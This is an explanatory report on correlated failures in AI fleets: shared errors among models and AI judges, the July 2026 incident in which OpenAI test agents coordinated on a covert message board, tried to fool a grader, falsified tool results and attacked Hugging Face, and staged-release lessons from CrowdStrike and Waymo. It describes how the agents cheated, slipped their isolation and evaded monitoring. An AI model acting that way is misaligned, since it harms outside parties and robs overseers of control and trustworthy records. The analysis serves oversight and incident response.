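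The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a further million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected.

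Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three voting by majority failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Voting would have helped far more if the programs had failed independently. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that groups of three would then have averaged fewer than one failure in a million tests.

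The two studies disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities in it. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors in their programs to ambiguous or especially hard parts of the same specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, an operator whose agents keep failing together should check the instructions before paying for a second model, because that model would be given the same instructions.

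Surface differences between versions of a program don't reliably show whether they will fail separately. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly measured the correctness and variety of AI-written code, and that neither measure shows whether two versions fail on the same inputs. The risk of shared failure is greater if one model also checks its own work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same model writes, defends and tests software, some defects will be hard to see at every stage.

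### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. Some excess is expected because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even so, agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

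More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for a shared developer. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while the predicted increase was more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An operator who picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than one who picks at random.

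Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. Shared error does not explain the whole gap, because weak applicants would do badly under any sensible system. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has fewer real chances elsewhere than there are other employers.

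Shared mistakes also affect how models judge one another, because a judge is unlikely to catch an error it would make itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

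Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their results are correlations, and they used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, so they could not show that similarity caused the generous marks.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how identical copies fail together. When copies of the same model answered questions separately, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated betting market, increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference to accuracy. Much of the correlation seems to come from preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer people like. In one family of models, this training raised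 the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

The models were small, and the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. More importantly, all the copies answered the same questions. Copies working on different tasks will usually be less correlated, because a question that misleads one copy isn't put to the others. The figure of 0.68 therefore applies better to ten copies checking one result than to 10,000 agents processing 10,000 different invoices. If the invoices all contain the same unusual date, though, the agents' errors become more correlated.

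### What a new prompt, model or developer buys

Several research teams have measured how much the correlation falls when AI judges come from different models, families or developers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included some of the most capable recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each 91 to 93 per cent accurate,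 but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and together were worth 1.4 judges.

| Comparison | Correlation if shared | Correlation if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Model family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Model family (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Developer, most capable models only (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

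The rows are not strictly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but correlation drops most when identical copies are replaced with different models. Among the most capable models, switching developers does not reduce it further. Even at a correlation of 0.34, any number of judges is at most as useful as about three independent ones.

Changing the prompt usually does little to make the copies' errors less alike. Kohli reworded the question and reversed the order of the possible answers, with almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Begin and colleagues did better by giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Making the model's choice of words more random also lowered the correlation, but at the most random setting accuracy fell from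 about 70 to 62 per cent.

The biggest gain in independence came from mixing strong and weak models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the most capable models and five small ones with freely available weights. Adding the five small models to six capable ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. More independence does not guarantee better decisions if much of it comes from less accurate models. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent achieved by the three capable models from different companies, though the mixed panel did better on a second set of questions.

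This bears on the choice of a second monitor. If one monitor misses a fraction a of bad runs, another misses b, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

chance that both miss a bad run = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Adding an old or small model to a strong monitor can work better than adding another strong model. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of problems and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same problem 1 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors raises that to 6 per cent. Replacing the second monitor with a much weaker one that misses 35 per cent, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first monitor's, lowers it to 4.5 per cent. The weaker monitor may raise far more false alarms, and these correlations come from judging short answers instead of agents' transcripts.

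People are more independent of one another than models are, but Kohli estimates that ten people are worth only 4 to 6 independent votes on the same questions. The comparison favours people because the study counts the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer.

An operator should therefore measure diversity rather than count developers or model families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that such counts can overstate a system's diversity, and recommends estimating the relationships between models from their behaviour. A single correlation is not enough either. When Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key to imitate a weakness shared by some of the judges, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable.

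### Splitting a fleet between models

Suppose the operator of the completely correlated fleet divides its 10,000 runs equally among ten models, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance that all its runs fail on a given night. Suppose also that the models fail independently, though the evidence on real models doesn't support full independence. The average is still 10 failed runs a night. Losing all 10,000 runs at once becomes practically impossible, but at least one group of 1,000 now fails about one night in 100, whereas the original fleet failed about one night in 1,000.

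Using ten models instead of one helps if 10,000 simultaneous failures would do more than ten times as much harm as 1,000, for example because staff could do the work of 1,000 agents by hand but not of 10,000. However, the operator must then test, monitor and repair ten models, and one repair no longer reaches every copy.

Running different models also doesn't help when all the agents use the same broken database. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves that some shared risk can remain even if every agent runs a different model and suffers only independent shocks. This happens if changes in their common environment alter how strongly the agents respond.

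Splitting the work among different models can make matters worse when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If any agent can delete the customer database, using ten models instead of one means a deletion could happen on ten times as many nights. Removing the agents' permission to delete the database would help far more than adding models.

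## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show about overseeing many agents at once?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

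On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, with a shorter version in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined what the agents did and why.

### From one request for help to 700 attackers

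The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI let some agents work for days, and they rarely gave up.

All the agents installed software through one internal service. Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the service to leave a note asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

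Most of the messages were about cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out the right answer to any task, but they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not have one, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

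Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 mostly wanted to understand the grader, and about 30 mostly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

The incident weakens the case that agents will stay honest if they expect to be checked. These agents expected a grader to read every transcript, and they responded by trying to defeat the grader. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it worked honestly, so it had little to lose by cheating. Giving agents credit for reporting that a task was impossible might have removed much of the motive to cheat.

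The impossible tasks were a shared trigger. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of those discussed by agents on the message board. The agents then influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

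About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Using two models did not confine the failure to one of them, although OpenAI developed both.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several warnings before the first break-in, early on 11 July.

| Date | Warning | Response | Time from break-in |
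|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | On-call staff let the test continue | 2 weeks before |
| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage and found that agents had taken control of the software service | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
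| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | 5 days after |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests that day | 8 days after |

The May board began when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking for it. Other agents found the note and left their own. OpenAI had given many of them the same login for the software service, which makes it harder to trace an action to one agent.

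The response to the 27 June warning is the hardest to excuse, because responders largely understood what was happening two weeks before the break-in. They had traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and discovered that its agents were using the software service as a message board. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but OpenAI's account suggests that responders learned this only after the outage.

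The agents caused that outage by using the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI staff then took it offline, fixed the weakness they had found, and rebuilt it. Rebuilding erased the message board but did not change the weights of the research model, which had been in training while agents had a board and internet access. Agents reached the internet again about three hours after the first of the new runs began, and had a new message board later the same day.

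No warning at OpenAI stopped the attack. Much of the attack ended at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The 19 July alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found material that earlier agents had left in the software service and used it to regain administrator access. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover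 its part in the break-in.

People saw all three early warnings, so more alerts alone would not have solved this problem. Nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected the warnings, which separately looked like an odd training run, a noisy test and a broken server.

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. The table leaves out every alert from those weeks that turned out not to matter, and OpenAI has not said how many there were. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) report that an OpenAI research lead told Axios that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. They add that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents.

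The history of these warnings also comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the company's response, and their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July.

### Would a random check have found them?

OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched, so suppose there were 30,000. If 1,200 had joined the message board, they made up 4 per cent of the fleet. By the detection formula used earlier for random checks, a reviewer who picked 100 agents would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one participant:

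1 − (1 − 0.04)^100 ≈ 0.98

But it took several days for 1,200 agents to join, and by then agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Roughly three hours after the first message, when about 50 agents had joined, the same check would have had only a 15 per cent chance of including one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would have required about 1,800 checks.

However, a reviewer who recognised the board in one transcript could have found the other participants, because agents on the board read one another's messages. With most faults, one transcript doesn't list the other affected runs.

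The reviewer could also have focused on agents working on the 198 hardest tasks. OpenAI had never seen a model solve these tasks, so it could have identified those agents before the test began. If it had spread 30,000 agents evenly over all 898 tasks, about 6,600 would have had one of the hardest. Suppose 93 per cent of the first 50 participants were among those 6,600, to match the share of tasks discussed on the board. Checking 100 of the 6,600 would then have had about a 51 per cent chance of including a participant, more than three times the chance with a simple random check.

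Reading the transcripts would have been much harder than choosing them, because many were millions of tokens long. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, so reading 100 transcripts of that length would take 5,000 hours. An AI monitor would have had to do most of the reading.

Once OpenAI knew where the board was, it found 1,196 relevant transcripts with a simple text search. A text search takes far less compute than having a model read everything, but someone has to know what to search for. Staff could have searched for the earlier board after the June alert, but the July board worked differently, so the same search might have missed it.

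### OpenAI's claim about its new monitor

OpenAI says that if its expanded monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring it had at the time did not cover the runs behind the attack.

The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to help the monitor miss fewer cases of the same behaviour in its review of past runs. It is much harder for a monitor to catch an incident that its developers haven't seen yet. Wijk and colleagues did not test the claim.

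An agent found and shared the Hugging Face passwords about 19 hours before the first breach, so a warning more than a day ahead would have come before anyone had them. At that point, the signs of trouble were mainly an unauthorised message board, attempts to cheat and access to the internet. In June, responders had seen a message board and let the test continue, so the monitor would have helped only if staff had since begun to treat that behaviour as a reason to stop.

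OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts would probably have paused the test in June, since responders had confirmed the activity was real. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious, which it did not do at the time.

Agents in the test also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company found that its product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A very large fleet may still carry some risk, because a hundredfold reduction would turn 1,200 participants into 12, and a single agent started the board.

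### Agents that gave up their own runs

Operators regard a single cheap run as expendable, and many of the agents on the board came to treat their own runs the same way. They volunteered for experiments that could crash their run or make them fail their task, because the result might help other agents cheat. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments".

One long-running agent organised much of this work. It found the board about ten hours after another agent had started it, and took over that agent's notes. The two had the same task, but the long-running agent had far more compute left. It assigned work to hundreds of agents and appointed some as recruiters, who looked for agents that were nearly out of compute and had little to lose.

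Recruiters also approached agents that had seen the cheated answer. The agents called this being "poisoned" because they thought the grader would find the answer in their transcripts and fail them. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the group. It decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Some agents put their own tasks ahead of helping the group. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to try it, then decided that the risk to its own task was too high for the little the others would learn, and cancelled it minutes before finishing. But Wijk and colleagues found few signs of agents trying to benefit from the group without contributing. Agents usually shared what they found, even when it didn't help with their own task.

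An operator could easily mistake these sacrifices for routine failures. On 9 July, an agent warned others to stop an experiment after the agents that had volunteered for it fell silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes. The next highest count for any five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours was four. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the experiment had stopped all seven.

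Seven failed runs are not unusual in a fleet of tens of thousands. Comparing their failure times would have taken little effort and might have shown that the runs had something in common, but an alarm set to catch a rise as small as four to seven would probably go off often.

Ending one agent's run early would not have achieved much either, because its messages, files and instructions stayed on the board for other agents to use. The group could therefore continue after losing any one member. To stop it, OpenAI had to remove what the agents shared as well as the agents.

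None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all their transcripts, and it found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to report but never looked for one. A reporting tool would be easy to provide, but these transcripts give little reason to expect that many agents would have used it.

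Agents sometimes restrained one another. One wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. Another agent refused to join the attack. But such objections rarely changed what agents did, and agents seeking approval for an action often asked the board, which was full of agents taking part in the attack.

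### How outsiders investigated it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* argues that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and that public reports usually leave out useful records such as an agent's written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues got much of this from OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. The entries, many of them fragments of larger files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

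The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, although OpenAI had planned for two. During those first two days, they saw some of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Searching this way tends to find the most dramatic runs and miss less obvious participants. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them the much larger set.

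They checked the larger set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of the activity. Other operators could test a sampling frame in the same way, by starting from records of what agents did, such as emails sent or files changed, and checking whether each one leads back to a stored transcript.

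The researchers could not read everything, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the data. This took about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript, excluding people's time. That $300 is almost twice the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the AI Security Institute's test network. Investigating a run can therefore cost more than a seriously damaging run, although the $400,000 also covered work on the message board.

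The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

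GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying to protect other agents, but acknowledge they might have missed one. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They spot-checked the analysts' work where they could, but are still less confident in their conclusions than they would be for an incident small enough to study by hand. However, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

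The transcripts were not fully reliable, because about 7 per cent contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the grader rather than people. The researchers found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in transcripts OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim unless the monitors use a different record.

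METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had found no earlier case of agents effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence from their logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch every incident it listed "if applied". The July agents did not erase the evidence either, and their written reasoning showed that they were cheating. But they came close enough to erasing the evidence that operators should keep at least one record of each action on a system that agents cannot reach.

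### What turned up afterwards

OpenAI then used its improved monitor to search millions of past training and evaluation runs, and found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of the cheating had earned the model rewards, which made it more likely to cheat again. Reviewing ordinary runs during training might therefore have revealed the problem before the July test.

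On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, agents had again used the internal software service to exchange answers between runs that were meant to be separate. In another, agents that had been told to use only local files put a workbook on public websites so that other agents could fetch it. OpenAI also found 27 notes in which an unreleased model told itself to ignore its developers' instructions.

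*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Outsiders had sometimes reported incidents before the company did, including one that month in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Under a new voluntary procedure, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

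A deadline that starts when someone reports a case does not cover cases nobody has found. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The published cases are a tiny fraction of those under review. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The totals are not directly comparable, because an incident can be almost any size. OpenAI counted the 27 notes as one incident, and the attack by 700 agents was also a single incident. To work out how often agents misbehave, outsiders would need to know how many runs each company searched, how many of those were affected, and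 how many cases the search likely missed.

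## How do operators of large fleets contain and repair a shared fault?

When every copy has the same software, a bad update can reach the whole fleet within minutes. Companies that run large fleets of computers or cars often use staged release, giving a new version to a small part of the fleet first and to more of it only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they roll back to the version that worked. Some also divide the fleet into groups that share as little as possible, to keep a fault in one group from spreading to the others.

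### 78 minutes in July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called a sensor that watches a computer for signs of attack. The company regularly sends sensors small files that describe new threats. On 19 July 2024 it sent one that crashed Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million machines.

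CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new file, which required the sensor to compare 21 values, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had been in the code for months, but earlier files and CrowdStrike's tests had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never had to read it.

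A staged release of the July file would have revealed the fault almost at once. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, it would have exposed 85,000 of them and spared more than 8.4 million. Staging the earlier release of the code would not have revealed the fault, because no file triggered it yet.

The table compares first stages of different sizes, assuming that each crashed machine takes 15 minutes to repair. The last column is for a much rarer fault that affects one machine in 100,000.

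| Size of first stage | Machines that crash | Repair time | Chance that the stage includes the rarer fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 850 | 213 hours | 0.8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 85,000 | 21,250 hours | 57 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 850,000 | 212,500 hours | over 99.9 per cent |
| Everyone at once | 8.5 million | 2.1 million hours | practically certain |

The company needs fewer than 850 machines to catch a fault that crashes every machine. But a first stage that small would probably miss the rarer fault, so operators usually widen a release in several steps.

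Each step also has to last longer than it takes to notice a problem. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. If it had sent the file to 1 per cent of machines, then to the rest half an hour later, the rest would still have had it for 48 minutes before the withdrawal. Crashed machines stop reporting to the company, so an automatic rule could have halted the release much sooner, as soon as an unusual number of machines stopped reporting.

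Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so someone had to delete the file by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update, a difference within CrowdStrike's normal weekly variation. A rollback is more useful if each machine can do it alone, for example by keeping the last file that worked and returning to it after two failed starts.

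CrowdStrike designed these files to respond quickly to new threats, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. A staged release makes most customers wait for protection against an attack that may already have begun. Still, a delay of a few hours seems small compared with 2 million hours of repairs, and CrowdStrike has since accepted it. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company's plan to test each new file on a small group, then move it to "wider deployment rings" or roll it back.

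Customers also gained more control over when the files arrive. A hospital could, for example, update half of its computers a day after the rest, so that a bad update would not disable all of them on the same morning.

### Groups that share as little as possible

Staged release limits the damage from faulty updates, and dividing a fleet into separate groups also limits damage that starts inside it. Suppose an operator splits 10,000 agents into 20 groups of 500 and gives each group its own passwords, file storage and software service. An agent that takes over its group's service can then affect 499 others instead of 9,999.

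The division works only if the groups really are separate. In OpenAI's July test, each agent had its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, but the shared software service connected them all. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network control for high-risk work, one around each sandbox and one around the whole group of servers. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

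Separating agents into groups hinders work that requires them to cooperate. A single channel between groups, like the one Codex provided for OpenAI's mathematics agents, is a reasonable compromise because a monitor can read everything that passes through it and the operator can close it. But dividing the agents does not protect against a fault in the weights, because every group runs the same model and may meet the same trigger.

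### Waymo's cars all ask for help

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo, a robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

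During the worst of the outage, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. One car may have stopped several times, so the number of stalled cars may be lower than the "more than 1,500" reported by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

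Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services failed for the same reason as the system it was meant to back up. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Shortly before six that evening, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to park, and began returning them to depots in waves.

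Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Each car's request was sensible on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, but they failed when hundreds of cars needed confirmation from the same few people.

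### One remote worker for every 43 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. The workers answer questions from the cars but do not watch them continuously, so the ratio does not mean that each worker supervises 43 journeys. The figure dates from after the power cut. SFCTA reports that, at a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars.

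Suppose each of the 3,000 cars needs help once an hour on average, for one minute each time. About 50 cars then need help at any moment. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, more than 70 need help at once only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so 70 workers are enough.

Suppose 600 cars in one city stop at dark traffic lights within the same minute. Seventy workers need almost nine minutes to answer them all, even if they ignore every other city, and by then the first cars may have reached another dark light. To answer all 600 within a minute, the company would need 600 workers, or one for every five cars in its fleet.

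An operator that looked only at average demand would not foresee the problem. If each of the 600 cars made 20 requests on the evening of the blackout, the total would be 12,000. The whole fleet would make about 26 million requests in a year, so the blackout would add less than 0.1 per cent to the annual total.

Waymo can now replace thousands of answers to individual cars with one message to the fleet, which is less wasteful than employing 600 people for one bad evening. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that the company can inform the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

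Answering each car separately may not be enough. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear the jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent.

The next shared trigger may not be a power cut, which makes it harder to prepare for. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study on waiting times, sees a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Legal scholars quoted by Smart Cities Dive want regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A drill would test the ratio under the conditions in which it fails, which may never arise in a year of ordinary driving. Senator Edward Markey has asked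 the federal car safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote workers, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Recalls treat the design as the patient

Under American law, a carmaker must recall vehicles that have a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety or that don't meet a federal safety standard. The maker may find the defect itself, or the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), may find it and order a recall. The law sets no minimum number of crashes for a recall. Investigators start with what happened to one car and must then work out which other cars could do the same thing.

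Driverless cars are an unusually simple case, because all the cars running one version of the software share its faults. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The next month Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision, since the other 949 would have responded the same way.

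In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the cars' software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Two such crashes would be very unlikely if the cars failed independently. Waymo issued its first recall, covering the software in 444 cars, and had already installed the repair by the time it filed the recall.

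Recalls have an advantage over case-by-case repair because the maker has to say which versions have the fault and tell the regulator what it changed. An operator who restarts a failed agent does neither. But a recall does not prove that the repair works. Waymo filed another recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further cases after the company had updated the software.

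AI companies could use a similar trigger. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs. Behaviour is a better test than the cost of the run or the damage it did, because an attempt that fails in one run may succeed in another. The list would have covered the June message board, which responders saw and allowed to continue. Unlike a carmaker, though, OpenAI decides for itself what goes on the list.

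### What exactly to stop

An operator who finds a fault in a fleet of agents must choose how much of the fleet to halt. OpenAI is developing tools that let responders stop evaluations by workload type, agent type, or task. In July, stopping every agent that ran on the unreleased research model would have left running the roughly 5 per cent of participants that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Stopping the ExploitGym test would have stopped the agents on both models, but not agents on other tests that could reach the same software service.

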